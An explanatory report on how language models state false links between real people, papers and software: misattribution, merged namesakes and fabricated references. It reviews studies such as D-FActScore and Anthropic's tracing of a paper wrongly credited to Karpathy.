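# Fabricated links between facts in language models' answers to scientific questions

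## How an answer made of true parts can be false

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer a scientific question by naming real people, papers and software and still be wrong because it states false connections between them. For example, a chatbot might credit Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, with a real paper that other people wrote. Researchers classify this error as a "hallucination", a broad term for fluent statements by a language model that are false or have no basis in its sources.

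An invented example is "Mara Ellingworth wrote the code Dustloom and used it in her 2014 paper *Rings Around Young Stars*." The sentence names three entities, or particular things: a person, a piece of software and a paper. It also makes four links, which are claims that an entity stands in a stated relation to another entity or to a property. These are that Ellingworth wrote Dustloom, that she wrote the paper, that the study in the paper used Dustloom, and that the paper dates from 2014. A reader could confirm that the person, the code and the paper exist without checking any of these links.

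### Predicting words and looking things up

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). It assigns a probability to every possible token, picks a likely one and adds it to the text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives the example that "sandwich" and "salad" are both likely after "tuna". In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers adjust the numbers inside the model (its weights) until its predictions match a huge body of text well. They then train it further on sample answers and human ratings so that it behaves like an assistant.

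Pretraining rewards likely text, which is often true, but it does not reward truth itself. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the resulting errors should not be blamed on producing text word by word, because their analysis predicts errors from any model fitted to the distribution of text, whatever order it produces the words in.

A model can answer by recall, using only what training left in its weights, or by retrieval, in which software fetches documents and gives them to the model before or while it answers. Retrieval helps, but a model can still state a wrong link when the retrieved document contains the right one. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a retrieved passage puts the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the model's summary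 of the passage puts it in the region's mountain ranges.

### The kinds of error

Suppose the sentence about Ellingworth is true. The main errors then look like this, again with invented examples.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conflation | Merging facts about two or more entities as if they were one | "Ellingworth, the author of Dustloom, also rowed at the Olympics." (A different Mara Ellingworth rowed.) |
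| Misattribution | Crediting a real work, result or tool to the wrong person or source | "Tobias Quennell wrote Dustloom." (Quennell exists and had no part in it.) |
| Fabricated reference | A reference to a work that does not exist | "Ellingworth (2016), *Gaps in Old Discs*." |
| Corrupted reference | A reference to a real work with wrong authors, title, year, venue or identifier | "Ellingworth (2009), *Rings Around Young Stars*." |
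| Unsupported citation | A citation of a real work that does not say what the answer cites it for | "Most stars have rings (Ellingworth 2014)." (The paper describes twelve stars and makes no claim about the rest.) |

An identifier is a code that should lead to exactly one work, such as a publisher's DOI for an article or a number assigned by the preprint server arXiv or the biomedical index PubMed. An atomic fact is a short statement of one piece of information, such as "Ellingworth wrote Dustloom", taken from a longer text so that someone can check it alone.

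Two kinds of check come up often. An existence check tests whether a named work or package is in a trusted record. It would catch *Gaps in Old Discs* but not the claim about most stars. Catching that claim takes a support check, in which a person or program reads the source to test whether it says what the answer cites it for. A model can also avoid the error by abstention, which means declining to answer or stating that the answer is not known.

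Huang and colleagues divide errors into faithfulness errors and factuality errors. In a faithfulness error, the output departs from the user's instructions or the supplied text, or contradicts itself. In a factuality error, it conflicts with the world or nobody can verify it. Among factuality errors, they distinguish entity errors from relation errors. Their example of an entity error is the claim that Thomas Edison invented the telephone, which names the wrong person, since Alexander Graham Bell invented it. Their example of a relation error is the claim that Edison invented the light bulb, which gives the wrong relation between the right pair, since he improved on earlier designs. The distinction is not entirely clean, because Edison, the telephone and the light bulb all exist, so both claims are false links.

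*Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) extends that scheme with "conflation of facts", which means blending separate pieces of information so that they appear connected, and with a group of reference errors made up of "source fabrication" and misattribution. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses eleven types. It separates fabricated entities from "fictional attribution", which means invented claims about real entities, and it classifies confusion between individuals as "factual inference error".

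Xu and colleagues also trained a detector on their error types, and its results suggest that wrong facts are hard to spot. It told faulty text from sound text with 89.10% accuracy overall, but often passed errors of factual inference and recall as correct. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors a detector finds with the share of its flags that are right, was only 26.87 out of 100 on inference errors and 35.90 on recall errors. The detector was a small model with limited background knowledge, so a larger one might well do better.

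None of these schemes has become standard. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, lists "amalgamated hallucinations", a category narrower than conflation that covers only a model's blending of several facts or conditions from one prompt. He also points out that inconsistent categories make error rates hard to compare across studies.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, sort errors by whether rewording the question can correct them. An error is a "semantic illusion" if the model answers correctly under some rewording that adds no hints. It is a "confabulation" if no rewording works and the model never expresses doubt. They do not count expressed uncertainty as hallucination. The distinction is useful in practice because existing remedies worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations,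 which probably need outside information to correct.

Critics object to the word "hallucination" because in psychiatry it means perceiving something that is not there, and they say a language model perceives nothing. Emsley (2023), in *ChatGPT*, preferred "fabrications and falsifications", and Kim and colleagues cite a study in which 40.46% of researchers preferred "fabrication". Others favour "confabulation", a clinical word for false accounts that fill gaps in memory, partly because, as *Confabulation* (2024) explains, "fabrication" can suggest malice. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject "hallucinating", "confabulating" and "bullshitting" as misleading metaphors from the human mind. In this report, a "fabricated" reference is one to a work that does not exist, and the word implies no intent.

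### Why the links are the weak point

A researcher's name may occur in thousands of training documents and the name of a code in hundreds, but only one document, or none, may mention both. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where the poet Dante was born. Across many questions, this count correlated strongly with the models' ability to answer.

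Kalai and colleagues show theoretically that, for facts that follow no pattern, the error rate after pretraining should be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. Birthdays are their standard example, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and nothing in the name favours any of them. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% wrong. Authorship is a little less arbitrary because a paper's topic narrows the candidates, but that mostly helps a model produce a plausible wrong name.

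The same paper reports a small test from May 2025 in which three chatbots were asked, without web search, for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, one of its authors. Each gave a different plausible title, with a different year and university. None of the titles or years was correct.

Rarity does not explain everything, because a strong association can also produce a false link. "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" often occur together in text, so a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" when the answer is Honolulu. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, use this example. (They also give "studied in the city of Chicago" as a correct completion. Obama taught law in Chicago and took his degrees in New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, so that is a false link too.)

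To see how such errors arise, Cheang and colleagues ran 12,293 factual prompts through two small open models. They blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the rest of the computation and measured how much the prediction changed. A large change meant that the model had relied on associations with the name. The models produced wrong answers based on these associations through nearly the same internal steps as right answers. Detectors that read a model's internal states distinguished the two poorly, scoring between 0.48 and 0.69 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For wrong answers that did not depend on the name, the scores were 0.86 to 0.93. The association-driven errors were also more common for famous subjects. In one of the models, they accounted for 14% of answers about the group of subjects most viewed on Wikipedia and 1% for the least-viewed group.

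A model can combine true facts into a false answer even if its training text contains no false statements. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on artificial data in which one set of statements outnumbered a similar set by ratios from 2:1 to 100:1. The models tended to give the common set's answer to prompts from the rare set, and the rate of such errors rose linearly with the logarithm of the ratio. In the paper's words, "authentic facts are misassembled into false statements". Asked for a famous singer in North Korea, one model named Kim Jong Un because "North Korea" had influenced its answer much more than "singer". Larger models in these experiments were more prone to the effect, even though larger models usually store more facts.

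A model can store a link and still fail to produce it when asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each a statement about an ordered pair of entities. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025, had stored 95–98% of the facts. When asked directly, without reasoning first, they failed on between a quarter and a third. With reasoning, they still failed on 11–12%.

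Failures were more common on obscure facts and on questions that reversed the order of the original text. Among the facts it had stored, Gemini 3 Pro directly recalled 84.6% of those from popular pages and 63.3% of those from little-read pages. GPT-5 scored 82.9% on questions that followed the original order and 74% on reversed ones. When given multiple-choice options, the models did no worse on reversed questions, so they had often stored the link but failed to recall it without the options.

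That is encouraging for prominent facts, and newer models may do better still. But it probably overstates how well models do on scientific questions, because Wikipedia covers relatively well-known things, and the authorship of a specialist code may appear only in one paper's methods section.

### Fluent either way

A reader sees none of these differences. Kim and colleagues point out that current models are fluent by default, so readers can no longer use fluency to tell true statements from false ones, and a confident error gives them no cue to check it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports experiments in which users overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' default explanations. Longer explanations raised users' confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to match the model's internal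 confidence reduced the overestimation.

A model could warn the reader by declining to answer, but the usual tests discourage this. Kalai and colleagues observe that most of them award one point for a right answer and nothing for a blank or an "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points more on average than declining. Training a model to decline is also harder when a false link rests on a strong association. Cheang and colleagues got a model to refuse in 33% of those cases, compared with 82% of cases with no such association.

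### Four links at 90%

Even a good success rate per link shrinks quickly over a sentence. Suppose each of the four links about Ellingworth is right with probability 0.9, a figure chosen only for illustration. Suppose too that the errors are independent, so that a mistake in one link makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely. Then the chance that the whole sentence is right is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66.

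If each link between facts has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, about one in three sentences with four links will contain at least one false link. A passage with ten links has about a 35% chance of being entirely correct. For a four-link sentence to be right 95% of the time, each link would have to be right about 98.7% of the time.

Multiplying the links' probabilities assumes that their errors are independent, which is probably false. Kim and colleagues describe how models "snowball" an error, elaborating on a flawed premise to keep the text coherent. For example, a model that has named the wrong author may go on to give that author's university and usual journal. If each of the four links in a sentence is still right 90% of the time overall, the chance that all four are right ranges from 60%, when no two errors occur in the same sentence, to 90%, when all four links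 are always wrong together. The average number of false links per sentence is 0.4 in every case. Snowballing therefore produces fewer sentences with errors than independent errors would, but more errors in each of them, so a reader who finds one false link has reason to doubt those around it.

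## Facts about several people merged under one name

When two people share a name, a language model can make a false biography out of true facts. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked Llama-13b-chat, a 2023 model from Meta, for a biography of Dick Hanley. Wikipedia has pages on two men of that name, a swimmer and an American football coach. The biography gave the swimmer's year of birth, 1936, and the coach's year of death, 1970, so it appeared to describe one man who died in his thirties. Wikipedia supported every statement, so checking them one at a time would have found no errors.

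### Five hundred shared names

To see how common the error was, Chiang and Lee built AmbigBio, a set of 500 names picked at random from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list articles that share a title. Each name has an average of 4.6 Wikipedia entries. For each name, a search program fetched the five most relevant 100-word passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. These passages covered about 2.2 people with that name on average. The prompt told the model to write an accurate biography of "the person" using only these passages, and to cite them. Chiang and Lee left in the page titles, including labels such as "(Swimmer)", to help the models tell which person each passage described.

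They tested Llama-13b-chat, Llama-70b-chat, Vicuna-7b, Tulu-v2-13b-dpo, and the March 2023 version of ChatGPT. All five models date from 2023, so the results don't show how current chatbots perform.

When several people share a name, a model could write about only one of them, write separate biographies, or blend them into one person. A model's biography of John Hemming blended three men, starting with the historian and explorer, then giving him a second man's school and a third man's physics degree.

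### Two ways to score a biography

FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures how much of a long text is true. A program splits the text into atomic facts and checks each one against a trusted source, in this case Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that the source supports:

FS(y) = (1 / |A|) × Σₐ 1[C supports a]

Here y is the text, A is the list of atomic facts in it, |A| is the number of those facts, and C is the trusted source. The term 1[C supports a] equals 1 if the source supports fact a and 0 otherwise, and Σₐ sums these values over A. *OpenFActScore* (2025) points out that this measures precision, not recall, so a biography can score 100% however much it leaves out.

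Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore (short for Disambig-FActScore), first sorts the facts into groups. Two facts go in the same group if a reader with no outside knowledge might think that they describe the same person. Each group is then matched with the one real person whose Wikipedia page fits it best, and only that page counts as support:

D-FS(y) = (1 / |A|) × Σᵢ Σₐ 1[Cᵢ supports a]

The letter i numbers the groups. The inner sum, Σₐ, runs over the facts in group i, and the outer sum, Σᵢ, runs over the groups. Cᵢ is the Wikipedia page of the person matched with group i.

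The astronomer and the rower named Mara Ellingworth in the invented examples above show the difference. Suppose each has a Wikipedia page and a model writes a passage with ten atomic facts: "Mara Ellingworth (1978–2019) was an astronomer who studied physics, wrote the code Dustloom and published *Rings Around Young Stars* in 2014. She also rowed at the Olympics, won a bronze medal and coached a university crew."

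| Atomic fact | Astronomer's page | Rower's page |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She was an astronomer | Yes | No |
| Her birth year was 1978 | Yes | No |
| She studied physics | Yes | No |
| She wrote Dustloom | Yes | No |
| She wrote *Rings Around Young Stars* | Yes | No |
| *Rings Around Young Stars* came out in 2014 | Yes | No |
| She rowed at the Olympics | No | Yes |
| She won a bronze medal | No | Yes |
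| She coached a university crew | No | Yes |
| She died in 2019 | No | Yes |

Each of the ten facts is supported by one of the two pages, so FActScore is 10/10, or 100%. For D-FActScore, all ten facts form one group because the text reads as the life of one woman. The astronomer's page supports six facts and the rower's page supports four, so the group is matched to the astronomer and the score is 6/10, or 60%. If the model had written two separate biographies, the facts would have formed groups of six and four, each checked against its own page, and D-FActScore would have been (6 + 4)/10, or 100%.

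D-FActScore counts every misplaced fact equally, however serious the error. If only the year of death had come from the rower's page, the score would have been 90%, and the text would still have reported a living astronomer as dead.

### What the scores showed

Three freelance fact-checkers scored 300 of the biographies, 100 from each of three models. Each biography contained about 21 atomic facts. The fact-checkers first counted the people in a text without looking anything up, then matched each person with a Wikipedia page and checked the facts against it. Two annotators scored the same texts for a tenth of the sample. They agreed on the number of people in at least 90% of these texts and on 74–85% of the individual facts.

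| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Gap (points) | People a reader would count | People the facts came from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 6.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9% | 83.2% | 8.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 16.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The last two columns, which are averages per biography, explain most of the gap. Llama-13b-chat's biographies almost always appeared to describe one person but drew on facts about an average of 1.7 people. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person in the passages, although it still lost six points.

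The choice of metric also changed which model scored higher. Llama-13b-chat beat Tulu by 2.9 points on FActScore but lost to it by 4.8 on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee found that Llama-13b-chat was good at copying sentences from the passages, which kept the individual facts accurate, while Tulu was better at distinguishing between people with the same name.

They also built an automatic version, in which GPT-3.5 split and grouped the facts and ChatGPT checked them, and ran it on all 500 names. The gaps were 8.6 points for Llama-13b-chat, 8.4 for Llama-70b-chat, 5.7 for Tulu, 2.3 for Vicuna and 1.5 for ChatGPT. These are probably too small. On the biographies that people had also scored, the automatic version gave Llama-13b-chat a D-FActScore of 86.4%, eight points above the human figure. (The paper's abstract puts the drop for the four open models at over 10%, but in its tables only Llama-13b-chat's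 is that large.)

Llama-70b-chat scored only 0.4 points higher than Llama-13b-chat on D-FActScore, and it tended to include more people without separating them properly. Giving the models sample answers about people with ambiguous names did not reliably help either. When the models wrote about only one of several people who shared a name, they chose the one with the most Wikipedia page views in 45–55% of cases, so they did not simply favour the best-known person.

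### Why citations do not expose the error

The prompt asked for citations, but every citation can be correct even when an answer merges two people. The usual measure, citation recall, is the share of sentences that have at least one citation and are fully supported by the cited passages. This measure also scores each sentence separately. In the Ellingworth biography, the sentence about Dustloom could cite the astronomer's page and the sentence about rowing could cite the rower's page. Both citations would be correct, and citation recall would be 100%.

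Chiang and Lee argue this from the definition but did not observe it in their data. The five models' citation recall was only 55–73%, so none of them had the near-perfect citations that would have hidden the error. A careful reader could still catch the error by comparing the cited pages, since one would be about an astronomer and the other about a rower.

D-FActScore also misses some errors, because true facts about the right entities can still be linked falsely. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) introduced MontageLie, a benchmark of texts in which the individual claims are correct but the overall story is not.

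### Newer evidence

Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) found similar errors in *AmbigDocs*. They gave models documents about different entities with the same name and asked questions such as where Michael Jordan was educated. The models often gave ambiguous answers or merged the entities.

A search of preprints found no rerun of AmbigBio on models from 2025 or 2026, and no measurement of how often models mix facts about researchers who share a name. Several newer studies address closely related questions.

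The closest study to this topic is about medieval history. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *When Names Cross Scripts*, asked five models whether two mentions of a name in sources on the Mongol world referred to the same person. In five cases, different people had the same name, such as two women called Oghul Qaimish. Given only the names, the five models got none of these 25 decisions right. When they were also given evidence from the sources, such as dates and family ties, they got 24 right and abstained on the other. Five cases is a very small sample, but the improvement is hard to attribute to chance.

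Chen and Zhang also found that adding names can make a model less accurate. Qwen3-8B, a small model, correctly distinguished the two people in each of ten pairs when given only descriptions, but merged them when the names were added.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested whether models confuse scientists who have similar careers but different names. They wrote descriptions that fitted two scientists, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked the models which scientist was meant. Across 2,925 questions and eight set-ups of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, the error rate ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% when the models had only the candidates' names. Many errors remained even where the model correctly answered separate questions about the deciding facts.

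Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models about thousands of named people and things. Their prompts gave each person's role, affiliation and field to prevent confusion with namesakes. A model passed if it stated at least one specific, correct fact not given in the prompt. For an ordinary working researcher, only 40% of the models passed on average. Both a biography of the wrong person and an answer of "unknown" counted as failures, so the study does not show how often the models described a namesake.

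Models may rarely merge different people when they have good identifying information to start from and access to databases. In *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries*, Arvan, Osterholt and colleagues (2026) had an agent built on GPT-5.1 compile records of ten medical researchers from their names, institutions and grants. Two reviewers checked 507 findings and could reject a finding for being about the wrong person. Between them, they rejected 93, mostly for weak sources or overstated impact, and never mainly because the finding was about the wrong person. But the study covered only ten people at one university, and the reviewers did not check the publication lists line by line.

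Newer evaluations can also avoid FActScore's weakness by using a narrower source. *It's All Training* (2026) still uses FActScore but checks each fact against the Wikipedia article on the person in question, so a medal won by a namesake would not count as supported. However, the score would not show whether an unsupported fact came from a namesake or was invented.

### Asking models for co-authors

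Co-authorship is a simple link between two researchers, and public databases record it on a large scale. Kalhor and Mashhadi (2025), in *Remembering Unequally*, used it to test what models recall about 1,596 researchers. For each combination of ten fields and eight world regions, they drew ten researchers from the top quarter by citations and ten from the bottom quarter, all with more than 100 citations. They dropped four researchers for whom one database returned nothing.

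The study gave three models, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and Mixtral 8x7B, each researcher's name and field and asked for the top co-authors, without web search. It requested as many names as the researcher's Google Scholar profile listed. It then compared the surnames with those in Google Scholar, which listed an average of about 15 co-authors per researcher, and OpenAlex, an open index of research, which listed about 172.

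The score is the share of real co-authors whose surnames the model produced. For OpenAlex, Kalhor and Mashhadi divided the number of matches by the length of the shorter of the two databases' co-author lists, because a model asked for 15 people could not be expected to name 172.

| Model | OpenAlex, highly cited | OpenAlex, less cited | Google Scholar, highly cited | Google Scholar, less cited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
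| DeepSeek R1 | 70% | 35% | 21% | 9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 63% | 35% | 15% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49% | 32% | 12% | 6% |

All three models did better on highly cited researchers, whose names appear alongside their co-authors' names in many reference lists. This fits the earlier finding that models recall a link between two things better when more training documents mention both.

The scores overstate the models' accuracy. Two surnames counted as a match if their spelling was more than 60% similar, which is loose enough for "Wang" to match "Yang". Raising the threshold to 90% cut DeepSeek R1's OpenAlex scores to 33% for highly cited researchers and 10% for less cited ones, widening the gap from twofold to more than threefold. Kalhor and Mashhadi also removed refusals and lists with no basis in the databases before scoring. Some of the removed answers gave openly invented names such as John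 Doe and Jane Smith.

The differences between fields and regions are less clear. The paper highlights clinical medicine as a field where citations made no significant difference, but that holds only for some comparisons. DeepSeek R1 showed no significant gap in that field against Google Scholar but a significant one against OpenAlex. For researchers in sub-Saharan Africa, the gap was not significant for DeepSeek R1 on Google Scholar, but it was for Llama 4 Scout on both databases. The only region without a significant gap for Mixtral was North Africa, again only on Google Scholar. With at most 100 researchers per citation group in a region and 80 in a field, a missing effect may just reflect a small sample, or the model may have done equally badly on both groups.

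Kalhor and Mashhadi did not try to distinguish between people with the same name, and they warn that models may have merged researchers with common names. In one case, Mixtral's answer did not list a researcher's co-authors, on the grounds that he was a journalist and video game critic. That description may well fit someone else with the same name.

### Telling namesakes apart

The most direct remedy is to give each researcher a unique identifier. ORCID, a non-profit organisation, issues a 16-character number that stays the same when a researcher changes name or employer. If two papers carry the same ORCID number, they should have an author in common, even if they spell the name differently. But researchers have to register themselves, and the system only began in 2012, so many older papers carry no number and can't be matched this way.

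Without an identifying number, the usual evidence is affiliation, field and dates, but each can fail. Researchers move between institutions, and two people with a common name may work in the same field. Dates are better for ruling out a match than for confirming one. A paper from 1965 cannot be by someone born in 1978, but the years 1936 and 1970 could belong to one Dick Hanley or two. For people without a Wikipedia page, Chiang and Lee suggest following links between a person's homepage and their publication profiles, which works only if those pages exist and link to each other.

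Author databases also contain errors. According to *LEAD* (2025), the most common approach to telling authors apart starts by grouping them by surname and first initial. That puts Wei Zhang and Wen Zhang in one group, and a later step has to separate them. Grouping by initial can also split one person's papers between two groups. *Recent Developments in Deep Learning-based Author Name Disambiguation* (2025) notes that the same Chinese name can appear as Mao Zedong or Mao Tse-tung, which have different initials. *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (2026) describes how merged profiles inflate a researcher's citation count and split profiles scatter one person's work. A model that retrieves a merged profile can repeat its false links even if it cites the profile accurately.

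Language models cannot yet reliably clean up these records. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) tested two Claude models on 372 pairs of author names that shared a surname, a first initial and at least two co-authors. The input also included paper titles, journals and whether each author had an ORCID number. Claude Sonnet judged 154 pairs to be the same person, and Claude Haiku only 42. Both models judged 37 pairs to be the same person, and both were highly confident about only seven. The paper concludes that agreement between models is useful for sorting cases but cannot replace human review of common surnames.

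Arvan and colleagues point out that choosing the wrong profile affects every publication and grant that follows. Software can reduce this risk by asking for another detail before continuing. *mimeo* (2026), a tool that collects a person's public work, first checks whether the name is ambiguous and has the user pick the right person, or stops if no user is present.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested a similar safeguard in a simulated shop where two customers shared a name and postcode. Many lookup tools give no sign that more records exist, and the shop's original tool returned only the first match. Three of the four designs tested changed or revealed the other customer's account. The fourth avoided both by withholding the account number until the user gave a matching street.

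## A famous researcher credited with someone else's paper

Researchers at Anthropic asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku to name one paper written by Andrej Karpathy. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", one of the best-known papers in AI, but Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton wrote that paper. When the researchers asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous colleague of theirs, the model replied that it could not confidently name a paper he had written.

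The first answer would pass an existence check, because the man and the paper are both real. The error also doesn't come from a shared name, as it did in the biography of Dick Hanley. The model could evidently decline, since it did so for Batson, and it is unclear why it didn't for Karpathy.

### How a familiar name suppresses a refusal

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) is a plain-language introduction to research on the strategies that models learn for themselves in training, most of which developers do not understand. The researchers look for "features", patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to recognisable ideas, such as basketball or an unfamiliar name. Features can strengthen or suppress one another. The researchers trace these influences back from a word in the answer to map the steps that led to it. They then change the activity of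 particular features and check whether the answer changes as the map predicts.

They worked out the main steps with an easier question, which was what sport a given person plays. When they gave the model the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without chat formatting, it continued with "pickleball". The model had no information about Batkin, but pretraining favours naming a sport because such a sentence nearly always continues with one. When they asked about Batkin in a chat, the model replied with an apology and named no sport. Its later training as an assistant had evidently added something that blocks the guess.

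The map suggested that the block works like this:

1. Any question in chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, which push the model to open with an apology. Declining is therefore the default.
2. A person's name activates "unknown name" features, apparently also by default, and these strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the name is familiar from training, features for known people and known answers become active too. They suppress the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features.
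4. With the refusal suppressed, whatever features favour an answer decide what the model writes. For a question about sport, these are features for sports.

For Batkin, nothing suppressed the default refusal, and the model apologized. For Michael Jordan, the familiar-name features were strongly active, and the model answered "Basketball". For Karpathy, several of the same features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. The researchers think this was enough to suppress the refusal even though the model could not recall a paper by him. The features respond to a name, but the question was about a link between the name and a paper.

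### Turning the features up and down

The researchers tested this account by changing the features in both directions.

| Question | Normal answer | Change | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Batkin's sport | Declines | Turn up the known-answer features | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Batson's paper | Declines | Turn up the known-answer features | Gives a made-up answer, with a stronger effect as the change grows |
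| Jordan's sport | Basketball | Turn down the known-answer features | Sometimes gives a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Karpathy's paper | The ImageNet paper | Turn down the known-answer features a long way | Eventually declines |
| Jordan's sport | Basketball | Turn up the unknown-name features | Still does not decline |

The first four results fit the account, but the last does not. If unfamiliarity with a name were enough to cause a refusal, turning up those features should have caused one for Jordan. The researchers also had to change the features far beyond their normal activity to get interesting effects. Such large changes show that a feature can affect the answer, but they are weaker evidence that it decides the answer in ordinary use. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

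The study closely examined a handful of questions put to one small model from 2024, so it doesn't measure how often this kind of error occurs. Newer models may well name one of Karpathy's real papers.

### Name recognition in other models

The best support for the account comes from earlier work on different models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied two of Google's open Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata, such as where a player was born. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the cases in between.

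They then used a sparse autoencoder, a program that rewrites a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For each feature, they measured how well it separated known entities from unknown ones:

separation score = (share of known entities that activate it) − (share of unknown entities that activate it)

A feature that was active for 90% of known players and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85 for players. To find a feature that was active for known entities in general, Ferrando and colleagues took each feature's lowest score across the four types of entity and picked the feature whose lowest score was highest. To find one for unknown entities, they reversed the subtraction and did the same. The known-entity feature was active for "Michael Jordan", and the unknown-entity feature was active for the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and for "Turquoise Submarine",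 an invented Beatles song.

They tested whether these features affect refusals by asking the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature raised refusals to almost 100% for all four types of entity. Preventing the model from using that feature's direction cut refusals sharply. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, although in one example it made the model invent an answer about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. The larger Gemma model and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

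The two studies agree that name recognition influences refusal but differ on which features matter most. The unknown-entity feature had the most influence in Gemma, whereas in Claude the known-answer features did, and the unknown-name features failed on Jordan. The tests are not quite comparable, because the 100 Gemma questions concerned unfamiliar names, which the model already tended to decline to answer questions about. However, Ferrando and colleagues give an example in which the same feature made Gemma refuse a question about a well-known player. Their interventions were also strong, at about twice the size of the model's normal internal state.

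Ferrando and colleagues found their features in the version of Gemma that had only been pretrained, yet the features controlled refusals in the chat version. This suggests that chat training reused an existing way of recognising names. If so, the Karpathy error is easier to understand, because nothing in pretraining required name recognition to track whether the model could recall a particular fact about the person. Ferrando and colleagues' labels don't track this either, because they counted a player as known if the model got two facts right, even if it would get a third wrong.

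The features may also affect how the models recall facts. Parts called attention heads carry facts about an entity from its name to the point where the answer begins. The unknown-entity feature made these heads attend less to the name, which would leave the model with less information for its answer.

A later study, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), searched a dictionary of 32,768 features for one that marks wrong answers. It found a feature that produces the opening word of a refusal, typically "As", but no equivalent for wrong answers. The features most associated with wrong answers concerned the topic, the phrasing of the question or the format of the attempt. This fits the idea that a wrong answer is simply what the model writes when no refusal starts. It also makes detecting such errors from a single internal warning sign look less promising, although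 larger models might have one.

### Why this paper and not another

The suppressed refusal explains why the model gave a title, but not why it gave this one. The Anthropic researchers thought it a reasonable guess, since Karpathy is known for work on deep learning and the ImageNet paper is one of the field's most famous. Karpathy also co-authored a different ImageNet paper, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2015), so his name and the word "ImageNet" appear together in real references. The study concentrated on why the model answered at all, so these explanations for its choice of title are plausible guesses.

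Zhang and colleagues, whose experiments on rare and common statements came up earlier, give a similar example. They asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, and it named Kaplan, the lead author of a better-known paper on scaling laws, instead of Yi Tay. When asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, a Qwen model named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. In each case, the answer fits the common part of the question but not the part that should have ruled it out.

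The group had introduced the term "knowledge overshadowing" for this in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024). According to that paper, it arises when a question contains several conditions and some of them dominate the others. The 2025 experiments measured the strength of this effect using pairs of statements that shared some words and differed in one part. For example, if "Happy New Year" is far more common in training than "Happy Groundhog Day", a model may complete "Happy Groundhog" with "Year". The actual training data used randomly chosen tokens, so the models had no outside knowledge to draw on.

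The measure of displacement was a ratio:

R = (rate of giving the common answer to the rare prompt) / (rate of giving the common answer to the common prompt)

For example, if a model completes the common prompt correctly 90% of the time and wrongly gives the same answer to the rare prompt 45% of the time, R is 0.5. R rises with the logarithm of the imbalance between common and rare statements, so going from 2:1 to 4:1 raises it about as much as going from 50:1 to 100:1. Even a moderate imbalance could therefore matter for a researcher with a few papers in a field full of famous researchers.

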